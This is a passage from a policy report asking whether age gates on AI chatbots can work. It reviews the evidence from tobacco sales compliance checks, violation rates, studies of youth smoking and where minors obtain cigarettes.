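# Do age gates on AI products work? Evidence from tobacco, alcohol, vapes, pornography and social media

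## What an age gate does and how its success is measured

An age gate is any rule or device meant to keep people under a set age from using a product or part of it. Examples include a law against selling cigarettes to teenagers and a brewery web page that asks visitors for a birth date before showing them anything else. AI companies and lawmakers are now putting age gates on chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these gates shut minors out of a feature, and others move them to a restricted version.

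Few researchers have yet measured whether age gates on AI products work, and the evidence on other online gates is also recent. In its July 2026 *Report on the use of age assurance*, the British communications regulator Ofcom counted over 69 million completed age checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025. Ofcom called its findings early and drew no final conclusions about effectiveness.

Researchers have studied age checks on restricted goods for much longer. Since the 1980s, they have sent minors into shops to try to buy cigarettes, and American states now do this every year. Politicians already compare chatbots with such goods. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn listed alcohol, tobacco, firearms and strip clubs among the things that the law keeps from children in the physical world, and compared the virtual world to the Wild West. Transformer's *Child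 safety vs privacy*, an article on the hearing and its aftermath, notes that a bouncer who looks at an identity card keeps no copy of it, whereas an online check can leave sensitive data in storage. The comparison is still useful because researchers have studied what minors do after being refused tobacco or alcohol.

### Four kinds of age check

Age assurance is the term for all methods of establishing a user's age or age range. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Age assurance systems* (2025), covers alcohol and tobacco sales as well as access to online content, so the same terms apply to shops and websites.

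The weakest check is self-declaration, in which users only state their age, for example by typing a birth date into a form. Under the standard, a system that relies on self-declaration alone counts as ineffective for granting access to age-restricted goods or content. In Britain, the data protection regulator, the ICO, objects in *Age assurance methods* that self-declaration rests entirely on trust, and Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists it among the methods that cannot be "highly effective". American law has helped to keep it in use. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits the data that companies may collect about children under 13, but Transformer explains that, in practice, a company may accept a ticked box as proof that a user is older.

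Age verification relies on a document or record. A user photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie to match it, or logs in to their bank, which has their age on record and returns a yes or no on whether they are old enough. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a set of slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, rates the accuracy of both methods as high. But many adults have no such document or account, and minors are even less likely to have one. This matters when the age limit is 16 and a 16-year-old has to prove their age.

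Age estimation judges age from a physical trait, usually a face. The user takes a selfie and an AI model returns a likely age, much as a shop assistant judges by eye whether to ask a customer for a card. People look much the same just before and just after turning 18, so estimation needs a margin. This is usually a challenge age, set above the legal age, and customers below it must give stronger proof. US tobacco sellers must check the photo identification of anyone under 30, although the legal age is 21, according to the Food and Drug Administration presentation *The 5 Ws of Undercover Buy Compliance Check Inspections*. Ofcom tells online services that use estimation to apply a challenge age too, because face-based estimates are least reliable close to the age limit.

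Age inference guesses a user's age from behaviour and account data. A video service might conclude that a user is about 13 from what they watch and when they log in. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) points out that the method cannot classify a new user on first contact. Opinions on its accuracy differ. Australian evaluators called inference viable and effective in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E*, while Ofcom expressed "serious doubts" in July 2026 about the versions that some social media companies use.

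Some of that disagreement may come from inconsistent terms. ISO/IEC classifies analysis of behaviour as estimation and possession of a credit card as inference. Rescorla and colleagues use "inference" for checks against records tied to a person's identity, and treat behaviour as a separate signal. A company that announces "age inference" could therefore mean that it searches a commercial database or that it guesses age from a user's messages, and a regulator can't use evidence about one method to judge the other.

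Any age check can produce false passes, where a minor is classed as an adult, and false flags, where an adult is classed as a minor. ISO/IEC asks providers to report false passes as a percentage of all the minors checked and false flags as a percentage of all the adults checked. Raising the challenge age lowers the false pass rate but raises the false flag rate. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no system can keep out every minor without also blocking large numbers of adults. Ofcom separates technical accuracy, which providers measure in laboratory conditions, from robustness, which is how well a method performs in actual use, where some users have a reason to cheat.

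### How a compliance check works

Shops have faced field tests of this second kind, called compliance checks, for decades. To see whether the seller refuses, a minor or young-looking adult tries to buy or enter under supervision. The violation rate is the share of checks in which the seller does not refuse.

Oregon Health Authority's *Tobacco Retailer Inspection Protocol Manual* (2022) describes how inspections work for tobacco and vaping products. The buyer is 18, 19 or 20, too young to buy tobacco but legally an adult. Before each day's work, an adult inspector checks the buyer's age on a state identity card and photographs the buyer in the ordinary clothes the clerks will see. They travel in an unmarked car and park out of the staff's sight if possible. The buyer then goes in and asks for an assigned product, which is cigarettes in about four attempts in ten, e-cigarettes in three and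 cigarillos in three. The inspector watches from inside or outside the shop.

If the clerk asks for identification, an age or a birth date, the buyer must give the true one. If the clerk makes the sale, the buyer takes the product and receipt back to the car, where the inspector photographs the two together. The inspector then returns the product to the shop, tells the clerk and the person in charge that they sold to an underage person, and gives them a letter of failure. A shop that refuses the sale gets a letter saying it passed.

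Details vary between programmes. According to Minnesota's *Synar Annual Report FFY 2026*, the state's buyers are aged 17 to 20, ask for e-cigarettes first and carry no identification, so that shops don't learn their names and addresses. State law exempts them from punishment for trying to buy. In FDA inspections, the buyer and the inspector never identify themselves, and the shop is sent a notice within a week of a suspected sale, according to the flowchart in the FDA's *Undercover Buy Inspections*. The FDA also defines violations more broadly, counting both sales to people under 21 and failure to ask a buyer under 30 for photo identification.

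Penalties fall on more than one party. For a first violation, the FDA generally sends the retailer a warning letter; later violations can bring a fine or an order to stop selling tobacco. The retailer is liable even if no one in the shop knew the buyer's age. State laws generally make the sale a criminal offence. For alcohol, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, passes on a recommendation that penalties be large enough to deter sellers and that they be administrative, because administrative penalties are quicker and more consistent.

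States can also be penalised under the Synar Amendment, a federal law of 1992. Each state must inspect a random sample of its tobacco outlets without warning and keep the violation rate at 20 per cent or below. A state that fails can lose up to 10 per cent of its main federal grant for preventing and treating addiction, according to the *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*, rules from SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health. The state can avoid the cut by committing its own money to improving compliance.

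A violation rate depends on the buyer as well as the seller. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, by Lee, Gregory and colleagues, reviewed 47 records of American research on underage purchase attempts, including ten experiments on the test procedure. One experiment compared the usual test buyers, who were well-groomed non-smokers, with underage smokers who could dress, talk and behave as they liked. The smokers were nearly twice as likely to get a sale. After adjustment for the clerk's age, requests for identification and the community, their odds of a sale were 5.7 times as high, although this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 22). In another experiment, buyers who had already visited the shop four times without asking for tobacco had 5.5 times the odds of a sale that strangers had. Oregon forbids its test buyers to attempt a purchase when someone they know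 is in the shop. The rule presumably keeps the test secret, but it also excludes a situation in which a real teenager has a better chance of a sale.

The buyer's age and identification also affect the results. In a Massachusetts study from 1996 and 1997, 13-year-old buyers succeeded in 4.2 per cent of attempts and 16-year-olds in 30.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, buyers who showed a genuine card marked "Under 21" were 6.2 times as likely to get cigarettes as buyers who said they had no identification. Most of these studies are old, and newer licences make a young holder easier to spot. Still, Oregon's buyers carry identification and Minnesota's do not, so the same shops could score differently in the two states' tests.

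Lee and colleagues attribute the artificial scripts to a fear that a court might find entrapment, meaning that the inspectors had induced the offence. They think this fear is largely misplaced, because a compliance check only gives the seller an opportunity to break the rule. A violation rate from scripted buyers probably understates how often local teenagers succeed in buying, but it is still a fair way to compare the same shops from year to year if the procedure stays the same.

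### Four outcomes and three leaks

Even a perfect result on compliance checks shows only that sellers refuse minors. People often infer from this that minors don't get the product elsewhere, that they use less of it, and that they come to less harm, but each of these claims needs its own evidence. Inspectors can observe refusals, but researchers have to ask minors whether they have the product and how much they use. Harm shows up in hospital records, accident statistics or measures of mental health, often years later. For example, violation rates in shop checks fell, but whether the checks reduced youth smoking has long been disputed. A count of completed age checks, such as Ofcom's 69 million, does not measure refusals, access, use or harm.

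An age gate can refuse minors without reducing harm because of circumvention, social sourcing and displacement. Circumvention is a minor getting past a check, for example with a false birth date or another person's identity card. Social sourcing is a minor getting the product through a friend, relative or stranger who may lawfully have it. In both cases, a minor who has been refused can still get the product. Displacement is a shift from the gated product to another one, which may be safer or more dangerous. It can occur even when the gate works perfectly, and harm can rise as a result even though use of the gated product falls.

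Online, circumvention and social sourcing overlap. Rescorla and colleagues note that many age assurance methods allow an adult or an older friend to help a minor through, and the helper may only have to pass the check once. The account then stays open, whereas in a shop someone older has to buy each new pack.

The right measure of success also depends on the gate's purpose. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish blocking, which keeps minors out of a service or some of its content, from safer defaults, which let them in with different settings, and they name AI chatbots among the main uses of safer defaults. A gate that applies safer defaults succeeds if minors stay in the restricted version and come to less harm there, even though they still use the service. Minors may also have less reason to evade this kind of gate if the restrictions don't spoil the product for them.

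### One hundred minors

The outcomes can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 minors want a product and would all buy it if there were no age gate. With the gate, each tries one shop once, and the shops refuse 90 of them. Some of the 90 give up, and the rest get the product another way.

| What happens (invented numbers) | Minors | Have the product? |
|---|---|---|
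| The shop sells at the first attempt | 10 | Yes |
| Refused, then gets past a check (circumvention) | 10 | Yes |
| Refused, then supplied by someone older (social sourcing) | 40 | Yes |
| Refused, then switches to another product (displacement) | 20 | No, but they have a substitute |
| Refused, then goes without | 20 | No |

Suppose shops refuse 90 per cent of minors' attempts to buy a product, but 60 out of 100 minors get it anyway. The 60 is hypothetical, but the 90 per cent is close to a real figure, since Minnesota planned its 2025 survey of tobacco shops around a violation rate of 9.48 per cent. On paper, the shops in this example have half the 20 per cent violation rate that the Synar Amendment allows.

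The example overstates the gate's effectiveness in one respect, since real minors can try more than one shop. If each shop independently sells to one minor in ten, the chance that at least one of five shops will sell is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. For ten shops it is about 65 per cent. A minor whose friends know which shop sells to minors needs to try only that one.

In this example, stricter shops would help only a little. If inspectors halved the violation rate, shops would refuse 95 minors. If those 95 then behaved in the same proportions as the 90 refused before, the number with the product would fall from 60 to about 58. If parents and older friends instead stopped supplying ten of the 40 minors who get the product from them, and those ten went without, the number would fall to 50.

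An age gate can reduce use even if most minors can still get the product. Suppose that without a gate, 100 minors would each use one unit a week. With the gate, 20 still buy the product themselves and use one unit each, while 40 get it from someone older and use half a unit each because the supply is irregular. Total use falls from 100 units a week to 40, a 60 per cent reduction, although 60 per cent of the minors still have access.

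The gate's effect on harm depends on the 20 who switched. If harm rises in proportion to use, and the substitute does *h* times as much harm per week as the original, total harm is 40 + 20*h*, compared with 100 without the gate. A substitute half as harmful brings the total to 50, half of what it would have been. If the substitute is three times as harmful, total harm is the same as without the gate, and if it is worse than that, the minors as a group would have been better off with no gate.

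## Cigarettes in shops: compliance checks and the dispute over youth smoking

Cigarettes have the longest record of compliance checks of any age-restricted product. The average violation rate in American shops fell by about three quarters between 1997 and 2018, but researchers still disagree about whether that fall reduced youth smoking.

### From town ordinances to a national ceiling

In 1987, American public health advocates began trying to reduce youth smoking by making cigarettes harder for minors to buy, according to *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* (DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher, 2009). Many places already had laws against such sales, but officials rarely enforced them. In the first programmes, which were local, underage test buyers routinely visited shops.

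Woodridge, Illinois, became the best-known example. In 1989 the town passed an ordinance that licensed tobacco sellers, provided for compliance checks and made possession by minors an offence. Nearly two years later, the share of middle school pupils who smoked had fallen from 16 to 5 per cent, and the share who had experimented from 46 to 23 per cent, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evidence on the Effects of Youth Access Restrictions* (2015), a review by an expert committee that advised the US government. The first Woodridge study had no comparison town, so it cannot separate the effect of the shop checks from that of the possession rule or of a general decline in smoking. A later survey found that 8.1 per cent of high school pupils in Woodridge smoked regularly, compared with 15.5 per cent in nearby towns without active enforcement.

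Reports like the one from Woodridge helped persuade Congress to pass the Synar Amendment in 1992. Regulations issued in 1996 set the 20 per cent ceiling on violation rates and gave states until 2003 to reach it. A state that failed could originally lose 40 per cent of its grant, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Restrictions on Youth Access to Tobacco Products* (2015). The penalty is now 10 per cent.

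The programme measures sales and does not itself punish shops. Each state must check a random sample of shops large enough to estimate the violation rate to within three percentage points. States may not use the federal grant to pay for the checks, and they need not fine shops that fail. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025* describes the state's survey as a check on compliance and "not an enforcement activity". Federal officials have nevertheless pressed some states to add penalties to their checks.

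The threat to state budgets has softened. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, a state that misses the target can now keep its full grant by committing a sum equal to 1 per cent of its allocation for each percentage point of the miss. North Dakota receives about $7 million a year, so a violation rate of 25 per cent would require it to commit roughly $350,000. Findings of failure have been rare; according to SAMHSA's *Synar Program Annual Reports*, fiscal 2014 was the first year since 2005 in which the federal government found a state out of compliance. SAMHSA later waived penalties for high violation rates in fiscal 2021 to 2023, while states moved to the new age limit of 21.

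The FDA's inspections, which began in 2010, are instead meant to catch offenders, so they require neither a representative sample nor a target rate. Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in 2009 and told it to pay states to inspect retailers. In the early years the FDA asked states to use buyers aged 16 and 17 and to inspect neighbourhoods with a higher risk of violations. By 2014 the states had made more than 249,000 inspections under these contracts, and the FDA had issued 12,600 warning letters and 1,160 fines, or about one letter for every 20 inspections and one fine for every 215. Lee and colleagues report that by September 2015 the total had reached 495,000 inspections and the FDA had allocated $178 million, or about $360 an inspection.

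The FDA's inspectors concentrate on risky areas, so their results do not show how often shops in general sell to minors. The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that nobody knew how much the contracts had improved compliance.

### Violation rates since 1997

Every state reported a violation rate for the first time in 1997. The national average, weighted by population, was 40.1 per cent, and one state reported 72.7 per cent. The average fell to 17.4 per cent in 2001 and to a low of 8.5 per cent in 2011, then rose to 9.6 per cent in 2018, the last year in SAMHSA's national series.

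More recent figures come from individual states, and most of them rose sharply around the time the age limit changed. Much of that rise came from using older buyers in the checks. The California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025) gives the clearest case. The state sent in buyers aged 15 and 16 until 2018, when 5.4 per cent of shops sold to them. In 2019 it switched to buyers aged 18 to 20, and the rate rose to 17.9 per cent, probably because the new buyers looked old enough, or nearly old enough, to buy.

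Wisconsin's rate also more than doubled between 2019 and 2021. Officials blamed confusion between federal and state law (Wisconsin Department of Health Services, *Wisconsin Underage Tobacco, Vape Sales Rise in 2023*, 2023). Underage sales fell in 2024, according to WWIS Radio (*Wisconsin underage tobacco and vape sales decreased in 2024*). North Dakota Health and Human Services (2025) reported 32 sales in 373 attempts in its latest survey, half the previous year's rate.

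| State | Before the rise | Peak | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5.4% (2018) | 27.7% (2022) | 14.2% (2025) |
| North Dakota | 5.7% (2020) | 18.8% (2022) | 8.6% (latest survey, reported December 2025) |
| Wisconsin | 5.5% (2019) | 14.1% (2021) | 11.8% (2024) |

Oregon had the highest violation rate in the country in 2013, at 22.5 per cent. Its legislature created a licensing programme for tobacco retailers in 2021, and in the programme's first year 26 per cent of shops sold to test buyers aged 18 to 20. The rate had fallen to 11 per cent by 2025, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon sees big gains in youth protection through tobacco retail compliance* (2026). Inspectors visited more than 99 per cent of licensed retailers that year, whereas Synar surveys cover only a sample. Vincennes PBS's *Indiana reports drop in illegal tobacco sales* gives 10.5 per cent for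 Indiana in 2025, the lowest since 2013. In West Virginia, undercover buyers succeeded in 145 of 1,911 attempts (7.6 per cent) between July 2024 and June 2025, down from 10.1 per cent a year earlier, according to the West Virginia Bureau for Behavioral Health. Rates of around 10 per cent are therefore common again, although the test buyers are now older.

In the Californian survey, one shop in five did not check the buyer's photo identification, and 59.4 per cent of those shops made the sale, compared with 1.3 per cent of shops that did check. Roughly nine in ten illegal sales therefore happened because the clerk did not check identification. Pharmacies sold to 4.7 per cent of buyers, supermarkets to 6.7 per cent, and specialist tobacco and vape shops to 28.5 per cent.

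### What made shops refuse

Researchers agree more about how enforcement affects tobacco sales to minors than about how it affects youth smoking. Stead and Lancaster first published a systematic review of the evidence for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2000. Their update, *Interventions for preventing tobacco sales to minors*, includes searches up to April 2008 and covers 35 studies, 14 of them with a control group. They found that telling retailers about the law worked less well than active enforcement or broad educational campaigns, and that no approach achieved complete and lasting compliance.

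In the studies that the Institute of Medicine committee examined, underage sales fell by anywhere from less than 10 per cent to 68 per cent after officials began enforcing the law. In one Californian project, education alone reduced sales slightly, and adding police enforcement later reduced them much more. Repeated inspections also made the inspected shops less likely to sell to minors again. The committee found little consistent evidence on how many checks a shop needs, a question that researchers have studied more closely for alcohol.

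DiFranza looked for good practice by comparing the ten states with the highest compliance and the ten with the lowest. He concluded that a successful state needs an enforcement plan, a single responsible agency, continuing state-funded inspections, prosecutions, penalties and effective training for merchants. This comparison shows what successful states had in common, but it cannot show which of these measures caused their high compliance.

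Penalties may not always be necessary. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* (2022), a controlled study in Sweden, tested checks that came with information and a conversation with the manager and clerk instead of a sanction. Shops in the municipalities that used these checks sold cigarettes to young-looking adults less often. The researchers made 257 test purchases before and after the intervention, and moved two municipalities between groups after learning that one had not carried out the checks and the other had done so unasked. The result fits the Californian figures, since persuading a clerk to ask for ID would prevent most illegal sales.

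### Whether fewer sales meant fewer smokers

Stead and Lancaster gave most weight to three controlled trials that measured both shops' behaviour and teenage smoking. They concluded that the interventions had little effect overall on smoking or on how easily young people thought they could get cigarettes.

In Massachusetts, Rigotti and colleagues compared three communities that planned to enforce the law with three similar communities that did not. After two years, the share of shops refusing test buyers had risen from 35 to 82 per cent in the enforcing communities and from 28 to 45 per cent in the others. Smoking did not fall in the enforcing communities, and on one measure it rose slightly.

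Forster and colleagues randomly assigned 14 Minnesota communities either to a campaign for stricter local ordinances or to a comparison group. Daily smoking among teenagers grew more slowly in the campaign communities. But the share of test purchases that succeeded fell in both groups, from 36.7 to 3.1 per cent with the campaign and from 41 to 8.8 per cent without it. Clerks' refusals therefore cannot easily explain the difference in smoking. Forster's team suspected that other parts of the campaign had changed teenagers' behaviour.

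In Monterey, California, Altman and colleagues educated retailers and residents but brought no prosecutions. After three years, test buyers could not buy cigarettes in the two intervention communities, while in the comparison communities they succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. Smoking among the youngest pupils was lower in the intervention communities, but only for a time.

In their 2002 paper, *Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking*, Fichtenberg and Glantz reached a harsher verdict than Stead and Lancaster. According to a critical summary by the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research unit, they gathered eight studies covering at least 20 communities and correlated the percentage of shops that refused test buyers with the percentage of teenagers who smoked. If strict shops prevent smoking, the correlation should be negative. It was 0.116 for smoking in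 the past 30 days and 0.017 for regular smoking, and neither differed significantly from zero. They also tested whether smoking had fallen further in the communities where compliance had risen most. In 18 communities the correlation was 0.294 for smoking in the past 30 days, which is in the wrong direction for enforcement but again not significant. They found no evidence of a threshold above which compliance began to matter.

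Fichtenberg and Glantz also pooled the five studies that had control communities. Smoking in the past 30 days was 1.5 percentage points lower with enforcement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 2.9 points higher. They advised tobacco control advocates to abandon enforcement and spend the money on measures with better evidence.

Their data cannot support so strong a conclusion. With 18 communities, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 in size to reach statistical significance, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval of the pooled result includes a fall of six points, which would be a large benefit. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination also criticised the review for searching only one database, not reporting any assessment of study quality, and combining different measures of smoking. The review treated figures from the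 same community at the start and end of a study as if they came from separate places. Fichtenberg and Glantz acknowledged that their standard errors were probably too small, but that would have made enforcement look better than it was.

DiFranza and colleagues used a much larger dataset, covering 16,244 tenth-graders, most of them aged 15 to 17, from a 2003 national school survey. They matched each pupil to the average compliance rate in their state from 1997 to 2003. They also tested for the effects of cigarette prices, restrictions on smoking in restaurants, a national anti-smoking media campaign, and pupils' age, sex, race and parents' education. For each extra percentage point of compliance, the odds that a pupil smoked daily were 2 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.98, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.96 to 0.99). Restaurant rules and media spending had no significant association with daily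 smoking, so the final model left them out.

To estimate the national effect, DiFranza and colleagues multiplied this result by the actual improvement. Compliance rose by 10.4 percentage points over the period, which gave an estimated 20.8 per cent reduction in the odds of daily smoking. Prices rose by 94 cents in 1983 dollars, which gave an estimated reduction of 47 per cent, about twice as large. They found no significant effect on whether pupils had ever tried a cigarette. They expected this, because beginners usually get cigarettes from friends and buy their own only once they smoke every day.

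SAMHSA is too confident when it cites this study as evidence that the Synar programme is "directly responsible" for part of the decline in youth smoking. The study compares pupils in different states at one time, and states where smoking is unpopular may both enforce the law more strictly and have fewer young smokers. DiFranza and colleagues answer that cigarette prices reflect a state's attitude to tobacco, and that controlling for price did not change the result for compliance. But price is only a partial measure of attitudes.

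The estimate is also probably less precise than it looks, because compliance varied only between the survey's 36 states but the analysis grouped pupils by school. Its p-value was already 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The estimated effects are also suspiciously large. Daily smoking among tenth-graders fell from 18.0 to 8.9 per cent over the period, a drop of about 55 per cent in the odds. Price and compliance together would account for a drop of about 58 per cent, leaving no room for any effect from media campaigns, smoke-free rules or changing fashion.

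Other researchers who controlled for several tobacco policies at once have disagreed in the same way. The Institute of Medicine committee cites two such studies that found no link between youth access rules and adolescent smoking, and one that found less smoking where more retailers complied.

Abouk and Adams (2017), in *Compliance Inspections of Tobacco Retailers and Youth Smoking*, tested the FDA's programme by combining the number and location of inspections with the same national school survey, for 2010 to 2013. Inspections made it harder for young people to get cigarettes in small shops. Smoking fell among girls, but boys smoked as often and as much as before.

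Abouk and Adams suggest that inspections affected girls more because girls are generally better at buying restricted products under age. Lee and colleagues' review offers some support, since seven of its 12 well-controlled studies on the question showed that shops sold more readily to girls, five showed no difference, and none showed that shops sold more readily to boys. Even so, a result that appears in only one half of a sample is more likely to be due to chance than one that appears in both. The FDA also sent inspectors to neighbourhoods that it considered risky, so places with many inspections differed from places with few. Abouk and Adams's study covers only the programme's first years, before inspections could have affected a whole generation of teenagers.

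The main reply to the sceptics came from DiFranza, who argued in 2012 that earlier reviews had diluted the successes by including programmes that did not interrupt sales. In the Massachusetts trial, for example, retailers' legal challenges delayed enforcement, and the share of teenagers who bought cigarettes did not change. When DiFranza set aside such cases, every remaining programme was followed by a fall in youth smoking.

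This is a fair point about the early trials, but the sorting creates a new problem. DiFranza judged whether sales had been interrupted partly by whether teenagers reported buying fewer cigarettes. Teenagers also buy fewer cigarettes when they lose interest in smoking. The comparison could therefore count a town where smoking fell for some other reason as a success for enforcement, and would be likely to leave out a town where smoking did not fall.

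DiFranza's stronger argument is that restricted access may take several years to reduce smoking among older teenagers, because they began when cigarettes were easier to buy, and that the controlled trials ended after two or three years. On the central coast of New South Wales, officials prosecuted seven shops in 1996, most of which paid fines of A$1,000, and publicised the cases. According to the review *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, the share of shops that sold to test buyers fell from 30.8 per cent in 1994 to 8.1 per cent in May 1996. Smoking at least once a month among 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 25.9 per cent in 1993 to 22.7 per cent in 1996 and 17.1 per cent in 1999. Most of this decline came after sales to test buyers had fallen. But the study had no control region, so the decline after 1996 could equally reflect a wider fall in smoking.

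*Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* compared five reviews of youth access laws. It found no consistent effect on smoking and concluded that any effect seems to depend on strong enforcement. The Institute of Medicine committee thought enforcement probably reduces the total supply of tobacco to minors, but called the effect on their smoking "highly uncertain", mainly because minors can also get cigarettes from friends and relatives.

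### How many shops a minor has to try

The arithmetic shows why a large improvement in compliance might leave smoking almost unchanged. The table below extends the calculation in section 1 to other violation rates, still assuming that the outcome in one shop doesn't affect the outcome in the next. The last column is 1 divided by the violation rate.

| Violation rate | Chance of a sale within 5 shops | Chance of a sale within 10 shops | Average number of shops per purchase |
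|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 99% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 10 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 20 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 100 |

When the national violation rate fell from 40 to 10 per cent, the chance that a minor trying ten shops could buy cigarettes fell from near certainty to about two in three. In a state that just meets the Synar ceiling of 20 per cent, the same minor has an 89 per cent chance. Cutting that to one in ten would take a violation rate of about 1 per cent. In Fichtenberg and Glantz's review, every intervention community that reported compliance exceeded 82 per cent, but at that level a minor who tries five shops still succeeds 63 per cent of the time. This would explain why better compliance did not reduce youth smoking, although it does not prove that 99 per cent compliance would have.

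The last column supports the opposite view. Moving from 40 to 10 per cent makes each purchase four times as much work, which matters even if the minor eventually succeeds. The Institute of Medicine committee treats this effort, which economists call a search cost, as part of the price of a cigarette. Since young people tend to smoke less when cigarettes cost more, extra effort should also reduce their smoking. On this argument, there is no threshold to reach, and each improvement in compliance makes cigarettes a little less attractive. The argument applies best to teenagers who smoke daily, because they need a new supply every few days.

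How hard it is for a minor to buy cigarettes depends partly on whether the same shops sell each time. A minor must search again for each purchase if every clerk makes an occasional mistake, but only once if a tenth of shops always sell and the rest never do. An experiment in Colorado, reported by Lee and colleagues, suggests that reality lies between the two. Test buyers visited many of the same shops twice, about three weeks apart. On the first visit 16.8 per cent of shops sold, and on the second 15.7 per cent, but 25.3 per cent sold on at least one of the two. These figures imply that about 7 per cent sold both times, compared with the fewer than 3 per cent expected by chance. Roughly four in ten of the shops that sold on the first visit therefore sold again on the second, so a teenager who has bought cigarettes at a shop has good reason to go back.

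Minors who know which shops are likely to sell to them can succeed after trying even fewer. A minor in California who goes to three tobacco or vape shops has a 63 per cent chance of a sale, about the same as after ten shops with the average violation rate of 10 per cent. This is a reason for inspectors to return to shops that have failed and to types of shop with high violation rates. A random sample is the right way to measure a state's violation rate, but it reaches few of the shops that teenagers use.

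### Test buyers and real teenagers

All these calculations use the official violation rate, but in the experiments described in Section 1, underage smokers and familiar customers bought cigarettes far more easily than the usual test buyers. If the odds ratio of 5.7 for real underage smokers still held, a shop with an official violation rate of 10 per cent would sell to about 39 per cent of them, with a confidence interval of 14 to 71 per cent. The experiment took place in Massachusetts some 25 years ago, and clerks now ask for identification more often. But even the lower end of that interval would raise the chance of a sale within ten shops from 65 to 79 per cent.

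Buyers' success rates differ even when they follow the same script. In Worcester, Massachusetts, three non-smoking boys of about the same age made 292 attempts to buy cigarettes in 1998. One succeeded in 26.5 per cent of his attempts and another in 88.4 per cent. Their overall success rate rose with practice, from 45.5 per cent in the first third of the attempts to 60.4 per cent in the last third, and real smokers have far more practice than these boys had.

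Some programmes have made the test much too easy for shops. In Gateshead, in the north of England, Bagott and colleagues studied enforcement with test buyers no older than 13. Every shop refused them, yet 95 per cent of the young smokers in the area said they bought cigarettes from shops at least once a week, and smoking did not change. For similar reasons, the US General Accounting Office recommended that states stop using 15-year-old buyers, and Lee and colleagues would prefer all buyers to be 17, the oldest age under the legal limit at the time. Checks later moved to even older buyers, aged 18 to 20.

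DiFranza and colleagues list 14 procedures in state surveys that could make compliance look better than it was, and argue that such errors hide a real link between compliance and smoking. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they may help explain Fichtenberg and Glantz's result. But if official compliance rates are a poor guide to how easily teenagers can buy cigarettes, it is also hard to know what caused the lower smoking rates in DiFranza's high-compliance states.

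Surveys that ask young smokers where they get their cigarettes avoid this problem. Those in the Institute of Medicine committee's report show that buying from shops became less common, but by less than the official figures imply. The national violation rate, the share of shops that sold to test buyers, fell from 40 per cent in 1997 to about 10 per cent in 2013. Between 1997–2001 and 2010–2013, the share of tenth-grade smokers who had bought cigarettes over the counter in the past month fell from 35.9 to 24.2 per cent. Among smokers under 18 in the final year of high school, it fell only from 52.7 to 47.4 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because there were fewer teenage smokers by the end and those who remained were probably more determined.

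## Tobacco at 21: friends and relatives as suppliers

As shops refused more minors, fewer young smokers bought their own cigarettes. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a national survey of American high school pupils, 38.7 per cent of smokers under 18 said in 1995 that they usually bought their cigarettes in a shop or petrol station. By 2011 the share was 14 per cent. Most of the others got their cigarettes from other people, such as friends and relatives.

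The 14 per cent is well below the shares given in Section 2 for teenage smokers who had bought cigarettes over the counter. Those figures came from a different school survey, Monitoring the Future, and counted anyone who had done so at least once in the past month. A teenager who bought one pack and then smoked friends' cigarettes for three weeks would count as a shop buyer there, but probably not in a survey about usual sources. Neither survey measures how many cigarettes came from each source.

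### Who supplies young smokers

The Institute of Medicine committee analysed the 2012 National Youth Tobacco Survey, in which pupils who smoked listed every way they had obtained cigarettes in the past 30 days, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| How pupils who smoked got cigarettes, 2012 | Aged 9–14 | Aged 15–17 | Aged 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone offered them one | 46.9% | 41.0% | 30.8% |
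| Had someone else buy a pack | 31.4% | 36.6% | 9.9% |
| Asked someone to give them one | 32.3% | 34.4% | 23.8% |
| Bought a pack themselves | 10.8% | 20.3% | 71.1% |
| Bought from another person | 14.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Took them from a shop or a person | 26.2% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Some other way | 40.1% | 12.0% | 4.8% |

Among smokers aged 15 to 17, twice as many had accepted an offered cigarette as had bought a pack. The youngest smokers were about four times as likely as the 15- to 17-year-olds to have taken cigarettes from a shop or a person. Many of the youngest also chose "some other way", and the committee suspects that some of them got cigarettes from their families and did not want to say so, which means surveys probably undercount parents as suppliers. In New Zealand, where researchers asked about caregivers directly, the share of 14- and 15-year-olds naming them as a main source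 rose between 2006 and 2011, while the share naming friends fell.

The American survey does not distinguish between a friend who buys a pack for a teenager and a stranger whom the teenager approaches outside a shop. *A Qualitative Analysis of How Underage Adolescents Access Nicotine Vaping Products*, an interview study from New Zealand, suggests that friends are the more common suppliers. Many of the teenagers bought vapes through older friends or siblings, and one buyer often supplied a whole group. A minority got them through strangers they had met online.

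### Whether friends replaced the shops

Critics of shop enforcement argue that minors who are refused turn to their friends, and there is good evidence that some do. A study that followed Minnesota teenagers from 2000 to 2003 found that they became less likely to get cigarettes from shops and more likely to get them from other people. In Finland, which raised its age limit from 16 to 18 in 1995, purchases from shops fell and getting tobacco from other people became more common. In 1999, Finnish 18-year-olds were also more likely than those in the 1970s to say they bought tobacco for friends.

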